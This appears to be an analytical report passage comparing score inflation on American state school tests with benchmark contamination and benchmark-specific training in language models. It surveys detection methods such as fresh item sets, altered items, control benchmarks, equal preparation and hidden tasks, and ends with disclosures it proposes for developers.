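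Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP, the national test, rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The TAAS gain was about 2.4 times the NAEP gain for white pupils and as much as 3.3 times for pupils of colour. Klein and colleagues describe the TAAS gains as "several times" larger in all their comparisons.

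In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils' NAEP gains were between 0.25 and 0.43, well above the national trend, though their TAAS gains were larger still. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, Texas gained about as much on NAEP as the country did, or slightly more. The gap between white and black pupils widened slightly on NAEP, while on TAAS it narrowed to about half the size of the NAEP gap.

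TAAS had new questions every year, so memorizing last year's answers would not have helped pupils much. But the new questions closely resembled the old ones in type, wording, graphics and content. Texas released the old questions after each round, and some schools hired outside contractors to help prepare pupils. The gains carried over to unseen questions on the same test but mostly not to another test of the same subject, much like shallow generalization in language models. Klein and colleagues consider narrow preparation a plausible cause but don't claim to have established it.

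Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three further tests, two in science and one in mathematics, a few weeks after TAAS. Schools with high averages on one of these tests tended to have high averages on the others (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88). But schools' TAAS averages had little or no correlation with their averages on the other tests (−0.07 to 0.21). Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics correlated more strongly with TAAS reading (0.81) than with the other mathematics test (0.46). Some of that difference may come from format, because pupils had to write out their answers on the other mathematics test. The schools all came from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample, so Klein and colleagues hesitate to generalize from them.

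RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* investigated whether the large gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, reflected real learning. On the figures usually cited, Kentucky's mathematics gains were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. In one comparison, reading scores rose by three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but did not rise at all on NAEP.

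*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of Kentucky teachers. They attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

None of these comparisons is definitive proof of inflation because, as Neal notes, the two tests in such a study never have identical content. If Texas schools had taught something valuable that TAAS tested and NAEP did not, the results would look much the same. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, but they ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. Different content could easily explain a modest gap, but it is a strained explanation for a large reading gain that disappears on another reading test.

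### Cheating as the rival explanation

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, thinks it blames the wrong cause. In the 1980s, a doctor, John Cannell, discovered that every state using certain commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. Many researchers later cited this as evidence that high stakes lead teachers to teach to the test. In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) objects that these tests had no stakes. Schools ran them with little security and often reused the same questions for years, so teachers could cheat or come to know the questions.

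Phelps sorts tests by stakes and security to show which one matters:

| | Tight security | Lax security |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | No inflation (university admission tests, licensing exams) | Inflation possible (some state and district tests) |
| Low or no stakes | No inflation (NAEP) | Inflation possible (Cannell's tests) |

In language-model terms, Phelps attributes score inflation to item contamination, and Koretz attributes much of it to practice on a predictable distribution. Each could be right about different tests. Phelps's account fits Cannell's tests well, because schools reused the questions. It fits TAAS less well, because the scored questions changed every year. But Texas teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and there were documented cases of cheating in the state, so the Texas figures can't rule out his explanation. The survey of Kentucky teachers can't rule it out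 either, because teachers who had cheated would probably not have admitted it.

Phelps overstates his case when he calls lax security the necessary and sufficient condition for inflation, since his own table lists inflation only as "possible" under lax security. The secure tests also don't show that practice is harmless. If applicants prepare for an admission test equally hard every year, practice raises all the scores without producing an upward trend. According to Neal, applicants taking the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, spend time and money on techniques that probably build few lasting skills, but the scores can still rank them correctly if the better applicants find the techniques no harder to learn than weaker applicants do.

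Phelps also cites research in which pupils who spent a lot of time on test preparation scored lower than those who had ordinary lessons. It is therefore disputed whether practice without cheating can inflate pupils' scores much. Experiments on language models are more decisive because researchers can control exactly what goes into the training data. Training on new murder mysteries from MuSR's generator raised a model's score by about 20 points on mysteries it hadn't seen.

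He also objects to using NAEP as a check, arguing that pupils have no reason to try hard on a test without consequences, so the scores are unreliable. Klein and colleagues answer that a lack of effort should be fairly constant from year to year and so shouldn't distort the size of a gain. The objection is weaker with control benchmarks for language models, because researchers can run every test with the same settings. But a benchmark and its control can still differ in content, as they did when Spiesberger and colleagues used school science questions as the control for logic puzzles.

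### The skill depends on the claim

*Measuring what Matters* examines construct validity in language model benchmarks. Construct validity is named after constructs, the psychologists' term for abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning.

Koretz says that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from test scores, not of the tests themselves. A final exam in a statistics course may be strong evidence that a student has mastered basic statistics but only weak evidence that she is good at mathematics. Likewise, a benchmark's target skill is not fixed by the benchmark, but covers whatever range of tasks someone claims the score is evidence about.

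A test can fail to measure a construct in two ways. It may reward something irrelevant, which psychometricians call construct-irrelevant variance. Phelps gives the example of a test format so convoluted that decoding it becomes the skill being tested. Coaching exploits irrelevant features like this. A test may also leave out part of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation, which reallocation exploits.

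We can make the effect of omissions precise. Let c be the share of the claimed domain that lies within the benchmark distribution, counting each task by how often it comes up in practice. Let a be the model's accuracy on the benchmark distribution and b its accuracy on the rest of the domain. Accuracy on the whole domain is then

c · a + (1 − c) · b,

and the benchmark overstates it by

(1 − c) · (a − b).

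The overstatement is zero if the benchmark distribution covers the whole domain (c = 1), or if the model does equally well outside it (a = b). Model B has a = 70% and b = 40%, while Model C has 70% for both:

| Claimed domain | Share covered by the benchmark's 40 types | Model B's true accuracy | Model C's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 types | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 80 equally common types | 50% | 55% | 70% |
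| 400 equally common types | 10% | 43% | 70% |

Model B's training is the same in every row. The practice taught exactly the claimed skill if the developer claims only that the model solves the 40 types, but it was teaching to the test if the developer claims that the model solves word problems in general.

Popham's vocabulary list works the same way. Teaching all 500 words is teaching the skill, because the test is meant to measure knowledge of only those words. Koretz also allows for such cases, and mentions a teacher who tests a class on the week's word list and would be happy if everyone got nearly everything right. But if a school presented results from the 500-word test as evidence of a large vocabulary, the words would become a small sample of a much larger domain, and pupils who had studied only the list would have inflated scores.

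Practising one kind of code repair is not the same as teaching software engineering in this sense. SWE-bench Verified contains only repairs to Python projects. Software engineers also design systems, write new programs, review other people's code and work in other languages, so c is small under any reasonable weighting. Whether such practice teaches the wider skill depends almost entirely on b, and the evidence on b is mixed. The seven models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had mostly become worse at other coding tasks, while the model that Mehta and colleagues trained improved on all six tool-use benchmarks.

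Whether a model trained on a benchmark's task distribution has learned the target skill or only been taught to the test therefore depends on how much of the claimed domain the benchmark covers. A good score on fresh items is enough to support the claim of skill if the benchmark covers nearly all of that domain, but if it covers only a small part, supporting the claim takes evidence from tasks outside the benchmark's distribution.

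This criterion is hard to apply because nobody has a list of all the tasks that require reasoning or knows how often each one comes up, so two careful people could give very different values of c for the same benchmark. A developer can also exploit the vagueness by claiming that a model is better at coding, then retreating to a narrower claim about Python repairs when someone objects. Meeting Popham's demand for a clear description of what a test represents would make that harder.

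Counting task types can also overestimate coverage. Models that had practised IFEval's sentence limits with a different range of numbers did worse on the test, though a developer counting templates would have recorded complete coverage. Tasks of the same type can vary in difficulty, length, wording and available tools too, and an estimate of c should account for any variation that affects performance.

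### Skill bought with training data

A pupil who scores well on ten multiplications of three-digit numbers can probably do the rest of the 810,000 (900 × 900) such problems. A computer that stores every answer in a table would get all of them right, including any new test items, so by the coverage criterion it has the skill of multiplying three-digit numbers. But it couldn't multiply four-digit numbers, and many people would hesitate to say that it can multiply.

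François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, addressed this kind of case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy as much skill as it likes, either with training data or by building knowledge of the task into the system. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. In a much simplified form, the efficiency on one task is

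generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system already knew that bears on the task, experience is what it learned in training, and generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those it was prepared for. The multiplication table has the maximum skill and no intelligence, because every test item is already in its experience.

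Chollet's standard is stricter than the one that distinguishes Model B from Model C. Model C solves unfamiliar word problems, but it might have needed millions of practice problems to learn how. A model that reached the same level after a hundred would be more intelligent by his measure, but no better at word problems. The difference wouldn't matter to a customer who only wants problems solved, but it would matter to someone predicting how quickly a model could learn an entirely new kind of work.

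The formula is hard to apply to real models. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't estimate its experience. Chollet also defines his quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can compute that length. The formula is more useful as a reminder to ask how much prior knowledge and experience a model needed to reach its score.

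It also explains why some claims can't meet the coverage criterion. If a developer claims that its model can solve unfamiliar problems, the domain is whatever the model wasn't prepared for. Any task the developer adds to the training data drops out of that domain, so more training can make more tasks familiar but can never cover the domain. A high score on a benchmark of logic puzzles supports the claim only while logic puzzles are unfamiliar to the model. Once the model has been trained on the benchmark's distribution, its score no longer supports the claim, even if the model gained a useful skill from the training.

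### Training on every useful task

Developers may reasonably ask why unfamiliar tasks should matter. If people mostly use language models for programming, letters, summaries, spreadsheets and a few thousand other kinds of task, a developer could train a model on all of them. Users would then rarely give the model a kind of task it hadn't been trained on.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a fundamental objection to their own project. They acknowledge that generalizing beyond the training distribution is no longer the only goal of AI development, and that one alternative is to bring all common tasks into the distribution. Language models are already useful, so it may matter little in practice if their generalization is largely shallow. The researchers accept this objection as valid and give two replies.

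The classical justification for a test score assumes that training and test data are strictly separate. In the first reply, Spiesberger and colleagues argue that developers who abandon this separation should say so. They also maintain that nobody has yet tried testing a language model on truly held-out data, with the separation verified in open training data.

The paper's other reply is that even perfect "hidden interpolation" may differ in practice from generalizing beyond the training distribution. Interpolation here means handling a new case by its closeness to training cases, and it is hidden because users can't see which cases were used. The paper cites other work for this reply and doesn't test it, so it is more a reason for caution than a finding.

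The coverage criterion supports the objection up to a point. A developer that trained a model on every task in a domain would have taught it the skill, as the teacher of the 500 words did, and it would be odd to complain that the model had practised. Whether this applies in practice depends on how much of the domain the developer can reach.

Rare tasks make a domain hard to cover completely. Suppose a domain has a million kinds of task, and each kind's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common comes up a tenth as often as the most common. Training on the 1,000 most common kinds would cover about 52% of requests, and training on the 100,000 most common would cover about 84%. Real demand may be more or less concentrated than this, but in any distribution with a long tail, most kinds of task are so rare that training on any one of them adds little coverage. The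 domain also changes whenever someone releases a new programming library or a government changes its tax rules.

The objection defends training on all useful tasks, which is different from training mainly on the tasks in benchmarks. Suppose that practice on any kind of task raises a model's accuracy on that kind from 40% to 70% and does nothing for others. One developer trains on 80% of all useful kinds, chosen without regard to benchmarks. Its model would score about 64% on a benchmark drawn at random from useful tasks, which is also its accuracy across the whole domain. Another developer trains on every kind in the benchmark and only 30% of the rest. Its model scores 70% on the benchmark, higher than the first model, even though its accuracy on other useful tasks is only 49%.

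Training a model on useful tasks inflates its benchmark score only to the extent that it is trained more on the benchmark's tasks than on the rest of the domain. Koretz calls this imbalance reallocation. To get credit for broad coverage, a developer would have to show that its model does about as well on useful tasks that no popular benchmark includes.

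## Tests that tell the three cases apart

Testing on fresh items and new types of problem was enough to distinguish the three invented models. Real models are harder to test this way, because nobody can draw fresh items at random from the task distribution of a benchmark like GSM8K, or list all the other tasks its score is taken to represent. Researchers have to write new items that resemble the old ones or pick another benchmark that seems to measure the same skill, and either choice can bias the result.

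### Fresh items

The best-known test of this kind used school word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned by Scale AI. Human writers, working without language models, each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, so that the mix of short and long solutions matched GSM8K's. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed. They also removed some problems so that the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, because models do worse with large numbers.

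The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new ones may be slightly easier, but the researchers warn that the two sets are not identically distributed.

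The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorized them. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

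The leading models' results show that leaked GSM8K items had not raised their scores much, but they do not show how much the models had trained on similar problems. Newer models led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave them all the same training on such problems. If this kind of training caused the lead, it should raise GSM1k scores about as much as GSM8K scores, so comparing the two would not reveal its effect.

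Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) describes tests of over 50 models on 162 problems from recent contests. Many models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20 points. The researchers attribute this to contamination. They also found that 8 of the 2025 problems were already online in a similar form, so even a newly published problem may not be new to a model. These 8 were mostly easy, and the researchers think they didn't affect the overall results.

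For software, the usual method is to test a model only on issues that programmers reported after its training ended. This requires a cutoff date, which model developers don't always publish. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, assumes a cutoff three months before the model's release when it can't find one. If the real cutoff was later, some of the test issues may be in the training data. Older benchmarks also run out of fresh items. According to the study, most of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified and a similar Java benchmark date from before 2023, and nearly all leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later.

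Keeping the items secret avoids the problem with dates. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes 100 new software tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. But outsiders can't rerun a secret test to check a score, as *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, acknowledges. Testing a closed model also means sending the items to its provider, in some cases under standard terms. Zhang, Da and colleagues held back a few extra GSM1k problems in case the others leaked this way.

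### How large a gap has to be

Two sets of items will produce somewhat different scores even if nothing has leaked. If a model solves a share p of all possible items, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy on 250 items, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/250), or about 3.2 percentage points. The difference between scores on two separate sets of 250 items has a standard error of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points. An observed gap must be at least 1.96 times that, about 9 points, to be significant at the 95% level. A true gap of 9 points would reach this threshold only about half the time. For the test to detect a gap 80% of the time, the true gap must be about 12.5 points.

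| Items in each set | Standard error of one score | Gap needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 25 points |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 1,205 | 1.4 points | 4 points |

GSM1k is large enough to make an 8-point gap convincing. An AIME edition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 10 to 20 points between two editions could easily be chance for any one model. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't change which 30 problems are in the contest. Seeing the same gap in many models doesn't fully solve this, because they were all tested on the same two contests. If the 2025 problems happened to be harder for language models, uncontaminated models would look contaminated too.

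Other fresh sets are just as small. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, another competition, that don't ask for proofs or constructions. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, if a model solves half of all tasks, the gap between its scores on the 24 public and 76 private tasks would have to be about 23 points to be statistically significant.

### Altered and recited test items

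Researchers can also change the existing items and see whether the score falls. Each new item has an original to compare it with, so some of the chance variation cancels out. MaxxBench does this for 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changing the requirements or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updating the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a repeat of the comparison in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

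The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are probably real, because gaps of about 13 and 12 points would be significant for two unrelated sets of this size. But the altered tasks may be harder than the originals. A fair check would need a model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, and the repeat included only these two models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines "benchmaxxing" as optimizing for a benchmark without using its test items, for instance by training on data from the same distribution, and treats a drop on altered or newly written tasks as evidence of it. That doesn't fit Model B, whose score holds up on fresh items because its practice covers them too. A drop on close variants is better evidence of leaked items or near-copies. Same-distribution practice would explain such a drop only if the alteration broke a habit the model had learned from the practice tasks, such as a filename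 convention.

A model sometimes recites test items that were not in its prompt, which is more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other test items with their reference answers. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, and in one case it copied a misspelling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. Recitation on ERNIE's scale is very hard to explain without a leak. However, a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test, especially on paraphrases, which this check doesn't count.

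The researchers also recalculated each score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score doesn't measure what the model can do, because ERNIE could earn points only on the 19.9% of items it didn't recite. It solved about 86% of those items. Either the leak raised the original score by only about 5 points, or many of those items had leaked as well.

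Evidence from agents is less clear. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its answers for 34 of them included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 for its predecessor. In one case it gave the exact range for each voice in a piece of choral music. It might have known the usual ranges from textbooks, and an automatic judge produced the counts, but the difference between the two models is large.

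### Control benchmarks

Evaluators need tasks outside the benchmark's distribution to distinguish practice from wider skill. Researchers used IFBench to check IFEval scores this way, and the NAEP to check gains on American state tests. But two benchmarks are rarely equally hard. If a model scores 70% on one and 50% on the other, it may have practised for the first, or the second may be harder for all models.

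Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by comparing the model with others. Their method has four steps.

1. Run a set of reference models on both the original benchmark and the control.
2. Fit a curve H that converts a control score into an expected score on the original. A model at the 80th percentile of the reference models on the control should also be at the 80th percentile on the original.
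3. Subtract the expected score from the actual one, δ = S_original − H(S_control).
4. Resample the reference models and the test items many times to see how much δ varies by chance.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the control, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points.

The meaning of δ depends on the control. If the control is a set of new items from the same distribution, a large δ points to leaked items or near-copies, much as a GSM1k gap does. If the control is a different benchmark of the same skill, a large δ can also arise from practice. Dekoninck and colleagues call this second result "benchmark-specific contamination" and consider it the least severe type.

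The ConStat paper validated the method on 61 models deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark items or rewordings of them. With synthetic new items as the control, ConStat detected 98.4% of these models and estimated the size of the score inflation well. The paper gives no comparable results for models that had only practised on the same distribution, so the method is less well established for distinguishing practice from skill than for detecting leaked items.

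A control benchmark can mislead, as a result from Dekoninck and colleagues shows. Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36 points more than predicted from its MathQA result. Both benchmarks contain mathematical word problems, but GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while the MathQA test required an immediate choice between options. The researchers suspect that this difference explains the gap, because Phi-2 is a small model trained to reason in steps.

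ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them had been trained on GSM8K-style problems, the curve would include the usual benefit of that training, and only a model trained unusually heavily on such problems would stand out. The researchers point out that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. A claim about what a model can do outside the benchmark needs more evidence.

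A control on which the model scores near chance, like the True Detective test that Spiesberger and colleagues used, can miss real gains. Guessing on that test scores about 24%. If the model could solve 5% of the mysteries and guessed at the rest, doubling the share it could solve to 10% would raise its score by only about 4 points. With 250 items, a gain that small would usually be indistinguishable from random variation.

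### Equal preparation

Giving every model the same training before a test removes the advantage of those that trained for it earlier. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used this approach to find out why benchmarks rank models differently. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same examples from the benchmark's training data, then ran the test. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models in total.

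The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The average τ was 0.52 when they tested the models as they were and 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

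This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement arose because developers had prepared their models for different tests. But the fine-tuning itself could also have imposed a common order on the models. The researchers therefore measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this task before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78), so the order seems to have existed already. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

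A ranking after equal preparation shows how well models do once trained for the task, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call their "potential". A company that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know this. Someone who will use the model as it is should care more about its current performance, including on unfamiliar tasks. Equal preparation can also hide a real advantage if practice substitutes for wider skill, as it did for Models B and C.

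The method also needs practice data that many benchmarks don't include, and the result depends on which data the researchers choose. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

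Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, to teach it the format. The model then attempts each benchmark question several times, and they treat its most common answer as correct when calculating rewards. Since this trains the model on the test questions, they also trained it on only half of a benchmark and found that scores on the two halves were almost the same.

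They applied the method to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the original papers, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but after equal preparation the lead almost disappeared. A version that had learned from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference. The researchers conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. This is plausible, but practicing on the benchmark's questions may also have taught the base model some of the same useful mathematics. Testing the prepared models on a different benchmark without further practice would help distinguish these explanations.

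### Hidden tasks that differ from the public ones

A control benchmark becomes less useful once developers prepare for it, even if its items remain secret. The ARC Prize Foundation has had this problem with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. The first version had only 100 hidden tasks, and four competitions used them. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation had reported about 10,000 scores on these tasks to participants, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks.

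A more serious problem was that the hidden tasks resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, describes how a developer can exploit the resemblance. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating these steps can produce millions of practice tasks without anyone seeing a hidden one.

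The foundation believes that leading models had this kind of training for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle whose colours appeared only as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers, but the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much its score depended on practice.

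ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a good human player needs *h* moves to complete a level and a model takes *a* moves, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human therefore scores 1%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it without having seen it before, so the hidden games can be solved without practice.

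There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and the rest are for the foundation's competition. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, whereas in earlier versions the public and private tasks were much alike. The designers also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

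The foundation wants to exclude two kinds of preparation from its official results. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a model or its harness for particular public games and then testing it on them. To exclude this, the foundation doesn't report scores on the public set. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for this kind of game in general, either by training on artificial lookalikes, which is distributional teaching to the test, or by putting suitable strategies into the harness.

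In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by researchers who knew only a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore gave all models the same short prompt and no special harness or tools for the official results at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

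Results from special harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard. Developers report these scores themselves, and by default the foundation doesn't verify them. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness produced it.

Even an official score doesn't show how much a model practised on similar games. The foundation can control the harness, but it can't inspect the training data. The private games differ from the 25 public ones, but thousands of artificial games might still cover many of the private games' mechanics. Any developer could build such games, because the paper describes the grid, the controls and the design rules. Comparing public and private scores would not show how much a model practised either, since the private games are harder by design.

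### Which test to use, and what developers would have to disclose

| Test | What it can distinguish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recited test items | Leaked items from practice or skill | Finding none doesn't rule out a leak |
| Fresh items | Leaked items from practice or skill | New items may be harder, and sets are often small |
| Altered test items | Leaked items or near-copies from practice or skill | The changes may make the tasks harder |
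| Control benchmark, with ConStat's correction | Practice from wider skill | The control may measure another skill or be too hard, and the reference models may have practised too |
| Equal preparation | Uneven practice from other differences between models | It needs money, task data and access to the models, and can hide real differences |
| Hidden tasks unlike the public ones | Practice from wider skill | Developers can imitate the style once they know it |

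Information about the training tasks would make all of these tests easier to interpret, but leaderboards often don't require even the basics. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 18 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, or 13%, did not name the language model they used. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for routine decontamination reports, which would help with leaked items but not with practice. For outsiders to judge practice, a developer would have to disclose:

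- whether it used the benchmark's training split, construction script, harness or verifier to make training tasks
- how many tasks of the benchmark's kind it trained on, including those it bought, and how many attempts the model made at them
- what the tasks came from, such as code repositories or existing problems, and whether the benchmark shares any of those sources
- how much training the model had on other kinds of task within the skill the developer claims
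- whether benchmark scores influenced the choice of data or model version, and how many alternatives it compared
- when training ended, and which harness produced each published score.

The number of benchmark-like tasks a model trained on means little without the amount of other training. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 word problems, all from a benchmark's 40 types, the model's score probably overstates its skill with word problems in general. If another developer trains a model on 100,000 problems spread evenly across 400 types, including those 40, that model also sees about 10,000 problems of the benchmark's types, but there is much less reason to expect it to do worse on the other 360.

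Benchmark and control scores for a copy of the model trained without the benchmark-like tasks would be even more useful. Retraining a large model from the beginning would cost too much, but a developer could repeat only the stage that included those tasks. A developer that doesn't want competitors to see how it trains its models could let an independent auditor inspect the records and publish only the totals. The auditor would need the actual training logs, since the developer's own summary could leave out the most relevant tasks.
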